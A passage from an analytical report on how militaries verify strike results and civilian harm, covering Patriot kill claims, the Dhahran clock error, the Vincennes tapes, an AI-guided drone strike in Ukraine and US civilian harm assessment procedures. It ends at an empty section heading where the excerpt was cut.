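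Ground searches should have settled many of these cases, but the Army did few in Saudi Arabia. Davis (1992) told Congress on GAO's behalf, in *Operation Desert Storm*, that a key Army report relied on one engineer, who spent 24 days in the country in February and March 1991. He always reached the sites days or weeks after the impact, when people had often filled in the crater and removed the debris. In his draft, which covered about a third of the Saudi engagements, he assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless somebody had found damage from it, although some units had never looked for any. One photograph in the draft, supposedly of a disabled warhead, showed a fuel tank.

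The Army's other main source was a spreadsheet that an officer had compiled largely from telephone calls. In several cases, Patriot crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The officer told GAO that he had kept the spreadsheet to follow events and never meant it to analyze performance, but someone else used it for that purpose.

Even a careful search could mislead, because many Scuds were duds before any Patriot came near them. Lewis and Postol note that on 19 January, before the Patriots in Israel were operating, a Scud warhead hit a building in Tel Aviv and searchers recovered it intact from a jewellery shop on the ground floor. Had a Patriot exploded nearby a minute earlier, the Army might well have counted the dud as a kill. John Conyers, who chaired the House committee, wrote that the Army did count duds as kills whenever a Patriot had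 attempted an interception. The scorers needed to know how often Scuds failed on their own before they could credit the Patriot with a dud.

Israel had better data because its investigators quickly reached the impact sites after each attack, most of which were in a city. On the first day that Patriots operated in Israel, the batteries reported hits on missiles that went on to explode on the ground. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, told Congress that a team of Israeli experts, joined by Americans from the Army and the manufacturer Raytheon, had studied the interceptions in detail. The reports of hits turned out to be based only on the Patriot warheads having gone off where and when they should. Moshe Arens, the defence minister during the war, later said that the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

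### What the news cameras added

Television crews filmed many of the engagements. Lewis and Postol of MIT used this footage to analyse 33 interception attempts in 18 engagements. Their method depends on the fireball of the exploding Patriot. Air friction stops the fireball almost at once, so it marks a fixed point in the picture while the Scud keeps falling.

A news camera takes only 30 pictures a second. High in the atmosphere a Scud covers about 70 metres between one picture and the next, and nobody can tell when in that interval the Patriot exploded. Let J be the distance the Scud moves between pictures, and N the number of such steps between the fireball and the Scud in the first picture that shows the fireball. If the fireball lies on the Scud's path, the true miss distance is at least

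J × (N − 1)

If the fireball lies off the path, the explosion was probably too far away in any case. In one attempt over Riyadh on 26 January, N was about 9, so the Patriot exploded at least 560 metres from the Scud. Its pellets were lethal at 5 to 10 metres. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only when N was about 3 or more, and N averaged about 10 for those misses.

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, objected that video will always show the Patriot detonating late, making a successful interception look like a miss. His objection explains a gap of one video frame but does not easily explain a gap of ten. Sullivan and colleagues reviewed the technical objections, found them "largely wanting", and concluded that the Army should have used the videos.

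A later reply, *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, complained that Lewis and Postol's criteria for success virtually guaranteed a finding of total failure. The complaint has some merit, because a video can prove a miss but may show very little of a kill at night, kilometres away. Lewis and Postol write that they found no unambiguous evidence of even one destroyed warhead, which is weaker than evidence that there were none. Their case is strongest against the Army's 52% figure, which could be right only if many of the apparent misses were kills.

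Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, offered a simpler defence of the Patriot. He told Congress that more than 30 Scuds had fallen in each of the two inhabited areas and would have caused far more devastation without some protection. But Scuds were inaccurate, and Lewis and Postol note reports that fewer than one in four caused casualties or significant damage. Postol had also found more damage on the ground in Israel after the Patriots arrived than before. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a 96% success rate.

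The video footage most relevant to civilian harm shows five Patriot missiles diving into the ground, two in Saudi Arabia and three in Israel. Lewis and Postol judged that one of them probably caused casualties and damaged a building in Riyadh. Davis pointed out that the Army's assessment counted only damage from Scud warheads. It therefore could not have included harm from an interceptor.

The Patriot case was unusually easy to check. Much of the fighting took place above cities full of cameras, an allied government searched its own streets, and a congressional committee could obtain classified files. Investigators of a strike on a remote village would rarely have any of these advantages. The better radar data would have helped most, but crews had recorded hardly any of it.

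### The clock error at Dhahran

The Patriot had no built-in recorder. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports that portable recorders were available, but US commanders declined to attach them for fear that they might shut the system down. Operators could press a button to print some of the tracking data, but did not do so routinely. According to Lewis and Postol, digital recorders were used in three of roughly 47 engagements. The commanders' worry was reasonable, because a shutdown during an attack would have left the battery unable to protect anyone, but they seem to have underrated what they could learn from the recordings.

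Israeli commanders did attach recorders, and on 11 February 1991 the Patriot office in Alabama received data from them that revealed a fault. To follow a Scud, the radar predicted where it would appear next and looked only inside a small region around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the computer's clock, which counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. When the computer converted the count into seconds, it had only 24 bits to work with and lost a tiny fraction each time. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. If t is the number of hours since the crew last restarted the system, there have been 36,000 × t ticks, and the gate has moved by

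shift = v × 0.000000095 × 36,000 × t

where v is the speed of the Scud. At 2,000 metres a second, this comes to about 7 metres for every hour of operation.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Israeli recordings showed a shift of 20% of the gate after eight hours. The shift would reach 50% after about 20 hours, and the system would then stop tracking Scuds. On 25 February a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours, long enough for a shift of about 250%. When a Scud came in, the radar searched the wrong place and the battery did not engage. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans.

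An engagement record could not have contained this failure, because the battery launched nothing. A success rate based on engagements leaves such a case out of both the failures and the total. Search drones could fail in much the same way. If a drone does not attack the vehicle it was supposed to, there is no engagement to review, although this usually spares people on the ground. The same kind of failure is more worrying in a warning system that is meant to detect civilians.

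Army officials received the recordings two weeks before the attack, but the recordings' usefulness depended on how officials interpreted them. The officials assumed that no American crew would run a battery for eight hours at a stretch. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February, but did not use the data to work out when the old version would fail. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the system takes 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

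### The tapes of the USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas and flew toward it. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending to attack. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered the launch of two missiles, and 290 people died.

The ship's Aegis computers stored their signals on magnetic tape, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, an account on a history website. The tapes showed an aircraft holding a fairly constant course, climbing steadily and transmitting the same identification code throughout.

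The crew's reports were very different. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* summarises the official inquiry, a 53-page report by a team under an officer named Fogarty. The inquiry concluded that the crew had misread computer data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing. The crew believed the aircraft was descending at a fighter's speed, when it was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor. The Secretary of Defense approved the findings on 19 August 1988, in a memorandum at the front of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

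Before the inquiry finished, outsiders already had reason to doubt the crew's report that the airliner was descending. The radars of two American frigates, the *Sides* and the *Montgomery*, had shown it level or rising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*, and the control tower in Dubai also reported that it was not descending. Defence officials stressed at the time that the *Vincennes* had a far more accurate radar than the frigates, but that radar had also recorded a climb.

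Human error was only part of the cause, because the computer had changed the airliner's track number. *The Fog of War*, an account by the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, describes how Rogers asked for an update on track number 4474, the number his ship had first used for the airliner. He was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. By then the computer had merged its own track of the airliner with one from the *Sides* and adopted that ship's number, 4131. It had given 4474 to an American jet elsewhere over the Gulf. The answer was correct for the jet, and Rogers had no obvious reason to suspect he had asked about the wrong aircraft.

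This kind of error could easily recur in the log of an autonomous weapon. Suppose its software tracks a bus as object 12, loses it behind a building, and then assigns the same number to a military truck. Each line may be accurate, but a reader who follows object 12 through the log will believe that the weapon tracked one truck throughout. The reader would need the position data for object 12, or the video, to discover the switch.

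The captain of the *Sides* correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner because it was climbing gradually and gave off none of the radar signals of an F-14. There was still time to use his assessment, but he did not pass it on because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its more advanced system, had a better picture than he did.

Investigators could check the tapes in detail because the ship survived with everything on board, and because the tapes held low-level data that could be compared with signals other ships had received. This is the strongest example in favour of Ronald Arkin's view that machines can give a more accurate account than people under stress, but it applies only partly to autonomous weapons. The radar measured altitude and speed, and the crew drew the wrong conclusion from those measurements. In an autonomous weapon, software would both take the measurements and interpret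 them, so a log that kept only the software's conclusion would be more like the crew's reports than the tapes.

### The drone computer in Zaporizhzhia

The comparison cannot begin for the attack of 6 July 2026 because it is not established whether the drone kept an engagement record. The fullest account, Kramer's (2026) New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, mentions the navigation images and target code on the module but no camera footage, list of detections or flight log. The software may never have saved any of these, or investigators may have found more and withheld it because their country is at war with the drone's makers.

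The other evidence is mostly physical. The drone had no antennas, which first made Ukrainian air defence commanders suspect that nobody was steering it. Officials also showed reporters two test drones that had not exploded. The newspaper photographed the computer module inside and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed the model.

That confirmation covers only the hardware. To learn what the software did, the public has to rely on Ukrainian officials and on experts who examined or discussed the evidence. Several of them agree, and they may well be right. But files loaded before the flight would look the same whether the drone locked on to a propane tank or hit the wall before it recognised anything. If it hit the wall first, a log of selected targets would be empty even though three people died. A few saved camera frames with the matching detections could show which happened.

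The Russian crew knew the destination and perhaps the target types, but the drone sent them nothing after launch. They had no way to learn from it whether it had hit a tank, crashed in a field or killed people beside an apartment building. The same was true of the other drones in its group. A reconnaissance aircraft or a satellite might have shown them whether the petrol station was burning, although no public evidence indicates that anyone looked. If the station was intact, they could have concluded that the attack had failed, but not where the drone had gone.

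News from the city was probably the drone crew's best source. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, includes a photograph of the aftermath that Ukraine's emergency service posted on Facebook. The crew could have learned from local reports that people had died near the station they had aimed at, but they might not have known which of their drones was responsible or why it had missed.

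The Hindustan Times reports that Tetiana Bubynets died in hospital and the two men died later of their injuries, so no recorder on the drone could have captured the death toll.

Investigators could examine this weapon because the wreckage fell on the defenders' territory, a computer survived, and nobody had encrypted it. According to the Hindustan Times, a treaty rule banning weapons that choose their own targets but allowing ones that people aim would have to depend on this kind of evidence.

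### What the cases have in common

The low-level measurements mostly proved more reliable than the entries about results. The *Vincennes* recorded the airliner's climb correctly, and the Israeli recorders captured the drift of the range gate. The Patriot's "probable kill" entry stood for something the system had never measured, so nobody could work out a miss distance from it. Measurements can be wrong too, as the Patriot's own clock was, but a person with the data can find such an error and calculate its size.

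A second source was also a better check if it could fail in a different way from the first. The frigates' radars had no connection to the confusion on board the *Vincennes*, so their reports were a real test of the crew's account. The Army's ground study of the Patriot was a much weaker test, because both the study and the Patriot's computer tended to record success unless something contradicted it. The computer recorded a kill when the warhead went off on time, and the study recorded one when nobody had found damage.

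Agreement between two sources is weak evidence of a kill when both report success by default. Suppose that 10 of 100 engagements are real kills and that both sources get those 10 right. If the computer marks 70% of the 90 failures as kills, and the ground search misses the damage in half of the failures and so counts them as kills too, the two sources will agree on a kill in about 32 failures, even if their errors are independent. An analyst who trusts only the cases where both agree would count 42 kills, of which about three-quarters never happened.

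In two of these cases, machine records showed that people were wrong. The *Vincennes* tapes contradicted the crew, and the Israeli recordings contradicted the Army's belief that its batteries were tracking properly. In both, the machine had stored data that someone other than its operators could examine. The correct data were available before anyone died. The Army had two weeks to act on the recordings from Israel, and the *Vincennes* had the right altitude in its computers when Rogers gave the order to fire.

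## How do armed forces assess damage and civilian harm after a strike?

After a strike, American forces separately assess battle damage to the target and harm to civilians. Both procedures grew out of strikes that people aimed, in which someone usually knows roughly where and when the weapon hit. An autonomous weapon may attack without anyone knowing this, and parts of both procedures then lack the information they need.

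### From physical damage to the wider target system

American analysts follow the joint targeting manual and CJCSI 3162, an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. The Joint Targeting School's five-day *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) teaches the same method. Combat assessment, the broader term, covers damage to the target, damage to things nearby, how well the weapon worked, and whether to attack again.

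The 2018 edition of the manual, the latest available to the public, divides damage assessment into three stages. The table applies them to a hypothetical strike on a radar station.

| Stage | What analysts estimate | Usual sources | Radar station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | How badly the weapon damaged the object | Video from the weapon or aircraft, crew reports, early images | A hole in the roof and a fallen antenna |
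| Function | Whether the target still works, and how long repairs will take | Later images, intercepted signals and other intelligence | No radar signals for two days |
| Target system | What the loss does to the wider network | Results from many strikes, combined | A gap in the enemy's air defences |

Analysts grade their confidence in an estimate as possible, probable or confirmed. One clear image can confirm physical damage. Analysts are often less confident about functional damage, because a camera can't show whether equipment under an intact roof still runs. Estimates for the whole target system depend on many of these judgements, so they tend to be the least certain.

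A 2022 Pentagon plan told the Joint Staff to standardise the words that operations and intelligence staff use for degrees of certainty. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) judged that the Joint Staff's work might not achieve what the plan intended. A weapon's log would add another scale of certainty. The score in "truck, confidence 0.91" applies to the label the software gave an object before the attack, so an analyst cannot translate it into "probable" damage.

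The first estimate of physical damage often relies on a single source, which may be the attacker's own video. Suppose analysts have only the log line "truck 0.91, impact, success" from the invented munition that struck a farm truck. They can do little more than copy it into their own report. An overhead image would at least show a burned truck, and a careful analyst might notice the barn beside it.

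The later stages can reveal misidentification indirectly. If a strike destroys a military truck, the unit that used it may lose deliveries or ask for a replacement, while the loss of a farm truck doesn't affect the enemy. One missing reaction means little, but a pattern of them can suggest misidentification. Suppose logs record 60 military trucks destroyed out of an estimated 100, but enemy deliveries fall by only 10%. The enemy may have had more trucks than analysts thought, its drivers may be making extra trips, or many of the 60 trucks may have been civilian. Analysts would have good reason to recheck any images the munitions sent.

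The stages may have changed since 2018. The Pentagon approved a new, unclassified edition of the targeting manual in April 2026 but has not published it. Bloomberg reporters read it, and their account, carried by NDTV, mentions no change to the stages of damage assessment. According to Bloomberg, the manual describes people initiating actions in current practice and, in future, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also has new material on reducing civilian harm and a warning against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

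The new manual suggests that AI could compare target data from several platforms to check whether it is true. This could also help with damage assessment, unless the platforms all rely on the same image model and so make the same mistakes.

### From a report of harm to a decision

*Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), a separate Department of Defense document usually called Instruction 3000.17, sets the rules on civilian harm. Suppose an American munition hit the farm truck, and the sister of the person it killed sends the Pentagon a report online.

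Her report goes to a civilian harm assessment cell, a team at the regional command that should include people who know the local language and specialists in intelligence and post-strike analysis. The cell needs the date, time and specific location. It also needs some indication that people were hurt or property was damaged, and that an American operation may have been responsible. If the sister left something out, the staff should contact her where feasible.

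Reports can also start inside the military. Units that notice signs of civilian casualties during combat assessment must tell the cell as soon as they can. For an autonomous munition, this channel depends on the material the combat assessors had, and if they saw only one line of text, they have nothing to report.

A possible death requires an assessment or an investigation, but the burned truck might not, because regional commanders set their own criteria for damage to civilian property. The instruction's example covers only certain categories of site on the military's no-strike list. A farmer's loss could therefore go unexamined even if the weapon recorded it perfectly.

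Staff then conduct an initial review. They check whether the report duplicates another and search data on American operations for a strike that could have caused the harm. If they find such a strike, the case moves to a full assessment. Assessors must consider all reasonably available information, including evidence from outside the government. Nobody who took part in the strike may carry out the review or the assessment.

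The assessors then decide whether it is more likely than not that an American operation harmed civilians. They answer yes if they have reason to believe it did and no greater reason to believe it did not. Read literally, this standard is met even when the evidence is evenly balanced. Under the instruction, assessors do not need images to find that harm was more likely than not, because information about the results of military operations is often incomplete.

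Before the 2023 instruction, assessors seem to have required more evidence to accept a report. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini et al., 2022), a review that Congress required from the RAND Corporation, found that the military's standard for accepting a report was higher than the military said it was. It also found that officials rejected reports without sufficiently consulting outside sources. The 2023 instruction seems to respond to these findings. It also directs commands to stop calling reports "credible" or "non-credible" in public.

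A lower threshold helps only if assessors give the weapon's record its proper weight. Suppose the log contains no sign of harm. The odds that the strike harmed civilians, once assessors have read the log, are

odds after = odds before × P(no sign | harm) / P(no sign | no harm)

The top of the fraction is the log's miss rate, the share of harmful strikes after which it shows no sign of harm. Suppose the sister's account and a neighbour's photograph make harm 70% likely, which is odds of about 2.33 to 1, and the log would show no sign of harm after 98% of harmless strikes. If the log misses only 10% of harmful strikes, finding no sign of harm in it lowers the probability of harm to about 19%, and the assessors should reject the report. If it misses 95%, the probability falls only to about 69%, and they should accept the report.

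An assessor who assumes that the weapon's log would have shown a death will reject a report that they would have accepted, on the same evidence, had they known how often the log misses deaths. The assessment procedure does not require assessors to find out that rate, and for a new weapon it may be unknown.

If the test is met, the assessors estimate how many civilians died and were injured, and may give a range. A commander approves the result. If new information could change the result, the command must reopen the case or start an investigation, so the sister could try again with a medical record or a better photograph. Commands should publish results at least every quarter, with exceptions for secrecy, pending investigations and suspected disinformation. They can also offer condolences or payments before the assessment is complete.

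### Where an incomplete strike record can end a case

A case is most vulnerable to a faulty record during the initial review. If the reviewers cannot identify any American operation that might have caused the harm, they may recommend that the command take the case no further. Someone must approve that recommendation, and the commander can send the review back or order an investigation. But a commander who reads that no strike took place near the site of the reported harm has little reason to do either.

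This can happen even when the strike is in the log. In an earlier example, a one-minute clock error placed a strike 1.8 kilometres from where it happened. Reviewers who search within one kilometre of the village would not find that strike. A two-kilometre radius would include it but cover four times the area, and in a busy campaign it would bring in many unrelated strikes. The instruction requires windows of time and distance large enough to include every operation that might be responsible. Reviewers can choose such windows only if they know how large the weapon's errors might be.

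If a one-way drone flew without a radio link, there may be no record of where it struck. Reviewers could instead use its launch time and search area, which the crew should have recorded. They would check whether the reported harm occurred inside the search area, or within reach if the drone strayed, and whether the drone could still have been in the air at that time.

The instruction allows this approach because its test refers to harm from "U.S. military operations", so assessors do not have to work out which of ten drones hit the truck. They may also assess a series of operations in one area together. The risk is that reviewers will only search a database of recorded strikes, find no entry, and take that as evidence that nothing happened. An army could prevent this by entering every launch as an operation until someone has established where the weapon ended up.

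The same gap exists in strikes by crewed aircraft. McNerney and colleagues found that the records behind civilian harm assessments could be incomplete, that forces could not always reconstruct an operation, and that the US military did not always understand what its partners' strikes had done. If American and allied drones search the same valley, the American cell might correctly rule out its own drones and still not know who killed the person beside the truck.

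### What people at the site can add

In June 2008, American soldiers at an observation post in eastern Afghanistan watched a man, Naiz Mohamed, and his son digging beside a road. The soldiers suspected them of burying a bomb. When the pair did not react to warning shots, the company commander ordered the squad to open fire, and a soldier killed Mohamed. *In Search of Answers* (Mahanty, 2020) retells the case from the military's investigation.

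The squad then examined the site, found that the two had been working on an irrigation ditch, and reported the death. An officer began investigating the next day and interviewed members of Mohamed's family and community. He finished in 40 days with a report of more than 92 pages. He found that four soldiers using several different scopes could not have seen the ditch from their post. Studying the view through those scopes for longer would not have revealed the ditch, which the squad found by walking a short distance to the site.

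No squad accompanies an autonomous munition, and if it strikes far behind enemy lines, nobody on its own side can walk over afterwards. Its camera's view can also hide the one fact that matters. Mohamed's case also depended on soldiers reporting their own mistake. Mahanty's team found other cases in which investigators suspected that troops had falsified the first report.

A team from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School read more than 220 U.S. military investigations. Investigators had interviewed civilians in only about one in five, even where many American troops were nearby. Interviews are not always necessary, and they can put witnesses in danger. In 78% of the Afghan investigations, the military confirmed harm without an interview or a site visit, presumably because its own troops had often seen what happened. That share fell considerably in the later air campaigns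 in Iraq and Syria, where investigators relied on video and images that cannot show bodies under rubble.

In 2014 the military added a shorter assessment between the initial report and a full investigation, because it could not spend 40 days on every case from Iraq and Syria. Mahanty sees advantages in this, since nearly every report now gets some kind of check. But he also thinks much was lost, because full investigations often produced lessons for later operations and brought officers into contact with the families. For autonomous weapons, losing the lessons could be the more serious problem, because engineers need to know why the software chose the wrong target.

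### How the process ran in 2025 and 2026

Instruction 3000.17 was still in force in April 2026, at least formally. The Secretary of the Army had proposed cancelling it and the 2022 action plan behind it in February 2025, but the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, had not announced a decision. The Pentagon expects to finish reviewing the policy by the end of 2026. Federal law requires the department to have a civilian casualty policy, so it presumably could not cancel the instruction without replacing it.

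Commands began cutting back their civilian harm work before the decision was made. According to the Inspector General's report of May 2026, progress continued until early 2025 and then reversed. One regional command had largely given up its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025. The steering committee met in December 2024 but had not met again by September 2025, when the evidence ends. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises the commands, lost its leaders and many of its staff.

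The Army also stopped funding a data platform that was due to start operating on 1 October 2025. The platform would have given every command a standard way to report incidents of civilian harm and store the data. It could have helped with the matching step, although it could not have supplied an impact point that no weapon recorded.

Even before the cuts, many commands had little practice assessing harm because most had not carried out strikes recently. The Inspector General found that they needed standard training. Five of the ten commands had drafted their own policies by February 2025. A command that fields autonomous weapons for the first time might therefore have to learn the ordinary procedure and its weak points at the same time.

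The Under Secretary for Policy and the Inspector General disagree about whether the Pentagon is still obeying the law. The Under Secretary argues that it is, because it has named a responsible official and the centre still has full-time staff. The Inspector General replies that the law also requires the official to develop the policy and oversee compliance with it, and the centre to perform specific tasks. The Inspector General concludes that the department "may not comply" with its own instruction.

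Others go further. Just Security published an analysis arguing that the findings show violations of policy and federal law. In a July letter reported by The Intercept (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democratic lawmakers told the Secretary that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties. A former head of harm assessments at the centre called the Inspector General's report a "whitewash". The Inspector General's position is stronger than the Under Secretary's, because a named official without staff or data can oversee little. The reduced capacity is well documented, but whether it amounts to a violation is a question for lawyers.

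The effects may already be visible in the war with Iran. On the day the Inspector General's report came out, the top American commander for that war dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). The article links this to the abandoned database, which is a plausible but partial explanation. A database could have shown quickly whether American forces had struck near a particular hospital, but assessors would still have needed images, witnesses or medical records to learn who had died there.

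The Pentagon did announce a formal investigation into one strike in that war, in the weeks before it approved its new targeting manual. The strike hit an elementary school next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg's June account of the manual mentions the announcement but gives no result. Neither that account nor later comments from Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, describes the weapon as autonomous. Because the strike killed many people at a known building, reviewers had a place and a time to start from, and they would have much less to go on after a single death beside a farm track.

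The Pentagon evidently still accepts some outside reports of civilian harm. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon accepted three incidents in Yemen from 2025, all of which Airwars had referred to it.

### Checks in Ukraine and Gaza

In Ukraine, crews commonly fly a second drone to film an attack. Its camera keeps recording through the explosion and can show whether the target vehicle burned or the weapon missed. Although this drone belongs to the attacking side, its footage counts as outside data here because the drone did not select the target and survives the strike.

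Footage from a second drone can show that a "success" in the weapon's log is false, but it is less useful for assessing civilian harm. The drone's crew usually wants to know whether the vehicle is out of action, and may fly on once it knows. The drone cannot see people inside a building. To spot a bystander in the open, someone would have to watch the raw video and look at the ground around the target as well. Distance also limits this method, because an army that can keep a filming drone in radio contact above the target has less need of a weapon that works without a radio link.

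In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported that during the war in Gaza the Israeli military had skipped damage assessments after some strikes on low-ranking suspected militants whom software had marked. Its sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said this was done to save time. The military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its software was a tool to help analysts. People approved those strikes, so the weapons were not autonomous.

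The pressure to save time on checking strikes will grow with the number of attacks. If an army launches 200 one-way drones a day and each check takes an analyst two hours, the checks require 50 people working eight-hour shifts. Commanders may well decide to check only strikes on important targets. Nobody would then check strikes by a munition that searches for ordinary trucks, and the army would rely on the weapon's own log instead. McNerney and colleagues found that American commands were unprepared to deal with civilian harm in a war against a major power, where strikes would come much faster than in Iraq or Syria.

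### What each stage can catch after an autonomous attack

The table shows what each stage could correct in the log of an autonomous weapon, assuming that staff do the work properly.

| Stage | Omissions it can catch | Omissions it usually leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | A "success" that really hit a wall or an empty field | People under a roof or rubble, and later deaths |
| Function | A civilian object recorded as military, if the enemy shows no loss | A bystander next to a real military target |
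| Target system | Frequent misidentification over many strikes | Any individual mistake |
| Intake of reports | A death that the software never detected | Deaths that nobody reports, and much damage to property |
| Matching | Wrong times and positions, if the search window is wide enough | An attack with no record of its launch or search area |
| Harm assessment | Bystanders, wrong labels and later deaths, given outside evidence | Harm that left no witness, image or other trace |

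The damage stages all depend on knowing where to point a satellite or send an aircraft. When a drone's record is destroyed with it, analysts may know only that the drone came down somewhere within many square miles. They could look for fresh scorch marks, but after a few days of fighting there may be dozens.

In such a case, the army could first learn from the sister's report where its munition went. Analysts could then order images of the farm, see a burned truck beside a barn and also correct the damage assessment. For that to happen, the cell has to pass her report to the people who track the weapon's performance, even if the initial review found no matching strike.

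The person beside the truck might also have been a traveller no one in the village knew. The traveller's family, hundreds of kilometres away, could report a disappearance but could not give the cell a date, time or place to check against a launch. If the munition's record ended with the word "success", that record would probably remain the official account of the strike.

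## How often do a force's own records miss civilian harm?

Researchers comparing American strike records with evidence from the ground have usually found that the records missed most of the civilian harm. In Afghanistan, the first assessment from the air missed civilian casualties in about 90% of the cases where ground forces later found them. These studies all concern strikes that people ordered, often while watching live video. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of autonomous weapons.

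The studies measure different failures. A camera may not capture a death, an analyst may overlook it in the footage, or officials may decide that the dead person was not a civilian. A published casualty count can reflect all three failures, but it can also include deaths that outsiders reported, so its miss rate can be very different from that of the video alone.

### What the view from the air missed in Afghanistan

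The 90% figure comes from an unpublished Defense Department study. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* takes it from the report by Columbia Law School and the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) described in the previous section. The article does not name the study or give the number of cases.

The figure is a miss rate among strikes already known to have harmed civilians. Suppose aircraft carry out 1,000 strikes, 50 of which harm civilians, and ground troops later confirm the harm in 20 of those 50. If the first assessments reported no civilian casualties in 18 of the 20, the miss rate is 90%. That does not mean that 900 of the strikes harmed civilians, and it does not directly measure how often the first assessments missed harm in the 30 harmful strikes that nobody investigated.

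The way cases reached the ground troops could bias the figure in either direction. Troops have good reason to investigate when villagers report deaths from a strike that the air force had recorded as harmless, and a sample full of such cases would overstate the miss rate. They also have good reason to go when the video shows a body, and a sample full of those cases would understate it. If there were few cases, chance could also have shifted the figure. For example, 18 misses in 20 cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 68% and 99%. It seems safe to conclude that the view from the air missed most of the harm, but the precise figure of nine cases in ten is uncertain.

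The best public account of why this happened is the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010), which may be the same study. Sarah Sewall of Harvard University led it, with a core team of four. The team visited Afghanistan in February and April 2010, interviewed troops and officials, and analysed the international force's database of civilian casualties. The government has since released the study with many passages blacked out. The team warned that its data ranged from robust to non-existent. It reported that air attacks caused 60% of the civilian deaths US forces were responsible for between 2007 and mid-2009, so errors in assessing air strikes affected much of the total.

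Troops often had good reasons not to visit a site. The Taliban had learned to expect these visits and prepared ambushes. In some places, the terrain and distances that had kept ground troops out of the attack also kept them from inspecting the site afterward. Units that could not go said they relied on local people to bring casualties to the gate of the base. According to the study, that method misses people who live far away, have never heard of compensation, or fear the Taliban.

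The reporting form made the problem worse. Its four casualty fields, for enemies killed and wounded and civilians killed and wounded, normally stayed at zero until someone had checked on the ground. An officer who read "civilians killed: 0" could not tell whether a team had searched the site or nobody had been there. Sewall's team recommended entering "unknown" until someone had checked.

Suppose troops inspect 30 of 100 strike sites, find six dead civilians, and enter zero deaths for the other 70. The database then shows six deaths from 100 strikes. If the uninspected strikes killed civilians at the same rate, the real number would be 20. Entering "unknown" for those 70 would at least let a reader know that most of the evidence was missing.

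The coalition sometimes repeated these errors in public, announcing that a strike had killed no civilians when it had, or giving a number much lower than the true one. The study found that the United Nations, the Red Cross and Afghanistan's human rights commission sometimes had better, or at least different, information, but that in several prominent cases the coalition had not asked them for it. Afghan government allegations were often wrong, but some were more accurate than the first American reports.

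Even a completed entry could omit a failure. In February 2010, a missile killed about half a dozen Afghans who were digging in their village. The coalition's report recorded that the unit then met the families, but not that all four families walked out and declared that they would support the Taliban. The word "success" in a munition's log similarly shows only that a step was completed.

In *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013), a review of lessons for the Joint Staff, Larry Lewis wrote that reliable casualty numbers for Afghanistan existed only from 2009, the eighth year of the war, after the coalition had set up reporting procedures and a staff to run them. An army that introduces a new kind of weapon could easily repeat that delay.

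### What journalists found at strike sites in Iraq

In 2017, The New York Times Magazine published Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal's on-the-ground investigation of nearly 150 coalition air strikes against the Islamic State in Iraq. About one strike in five had killed civilians. According to The Intercept, this was more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged, which implies an official rate of at most about one in 155.

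Sampling error cannot explain a gap of that size. If the strikes had been a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between 14% and 26%, and even 14% is more than 20 times the official rate.

The choice of places is a more serious concern, because strikes in towns are more likely to kill civilians than strikes in open desert, and the coalition's rate covered its whole campaign. But location could explain the entire gap only if about 3% of coalition strikes hit places like those Khan and Gopal examined and the rest killed no civilians. That seems very unlikely in a war fought over cities such as Mosul. Interviews long after a strike can also produce mistakes about who died and which country's aircraft was responsible, but such mistakes would have to be extremely common to account for a 31-fold difference.

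If both rates applied to the same strikes, the coalition had failed to acknowledge about 97% of those that killed civilians. This is close to the 90% from Afghanistan, but the Afghan study tested the first assessment from the air, while Khan and Gopal tested what the coalition admitted after it had received outside reports and had time to investigate them.

They also found that the coalition often didn't keep good enough records for anyone to investigate a claim. RAND's review for Congress later found a similar problem with American records.

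Airwars (2023) found a smaller but still large gap across the whole campaign in Iraq and Syria. It had tracked at least 8,198 civilian deaths from coalition actions, while the coalition had admitted to 1,437 casualties. Airwars relies heavily on local reports and has not inspected every site, so its total is less certain than an estimate from a ground sample. The coalition learned of many of the incidents it accepted from Airwars.

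### Deaths that were visible in the footage

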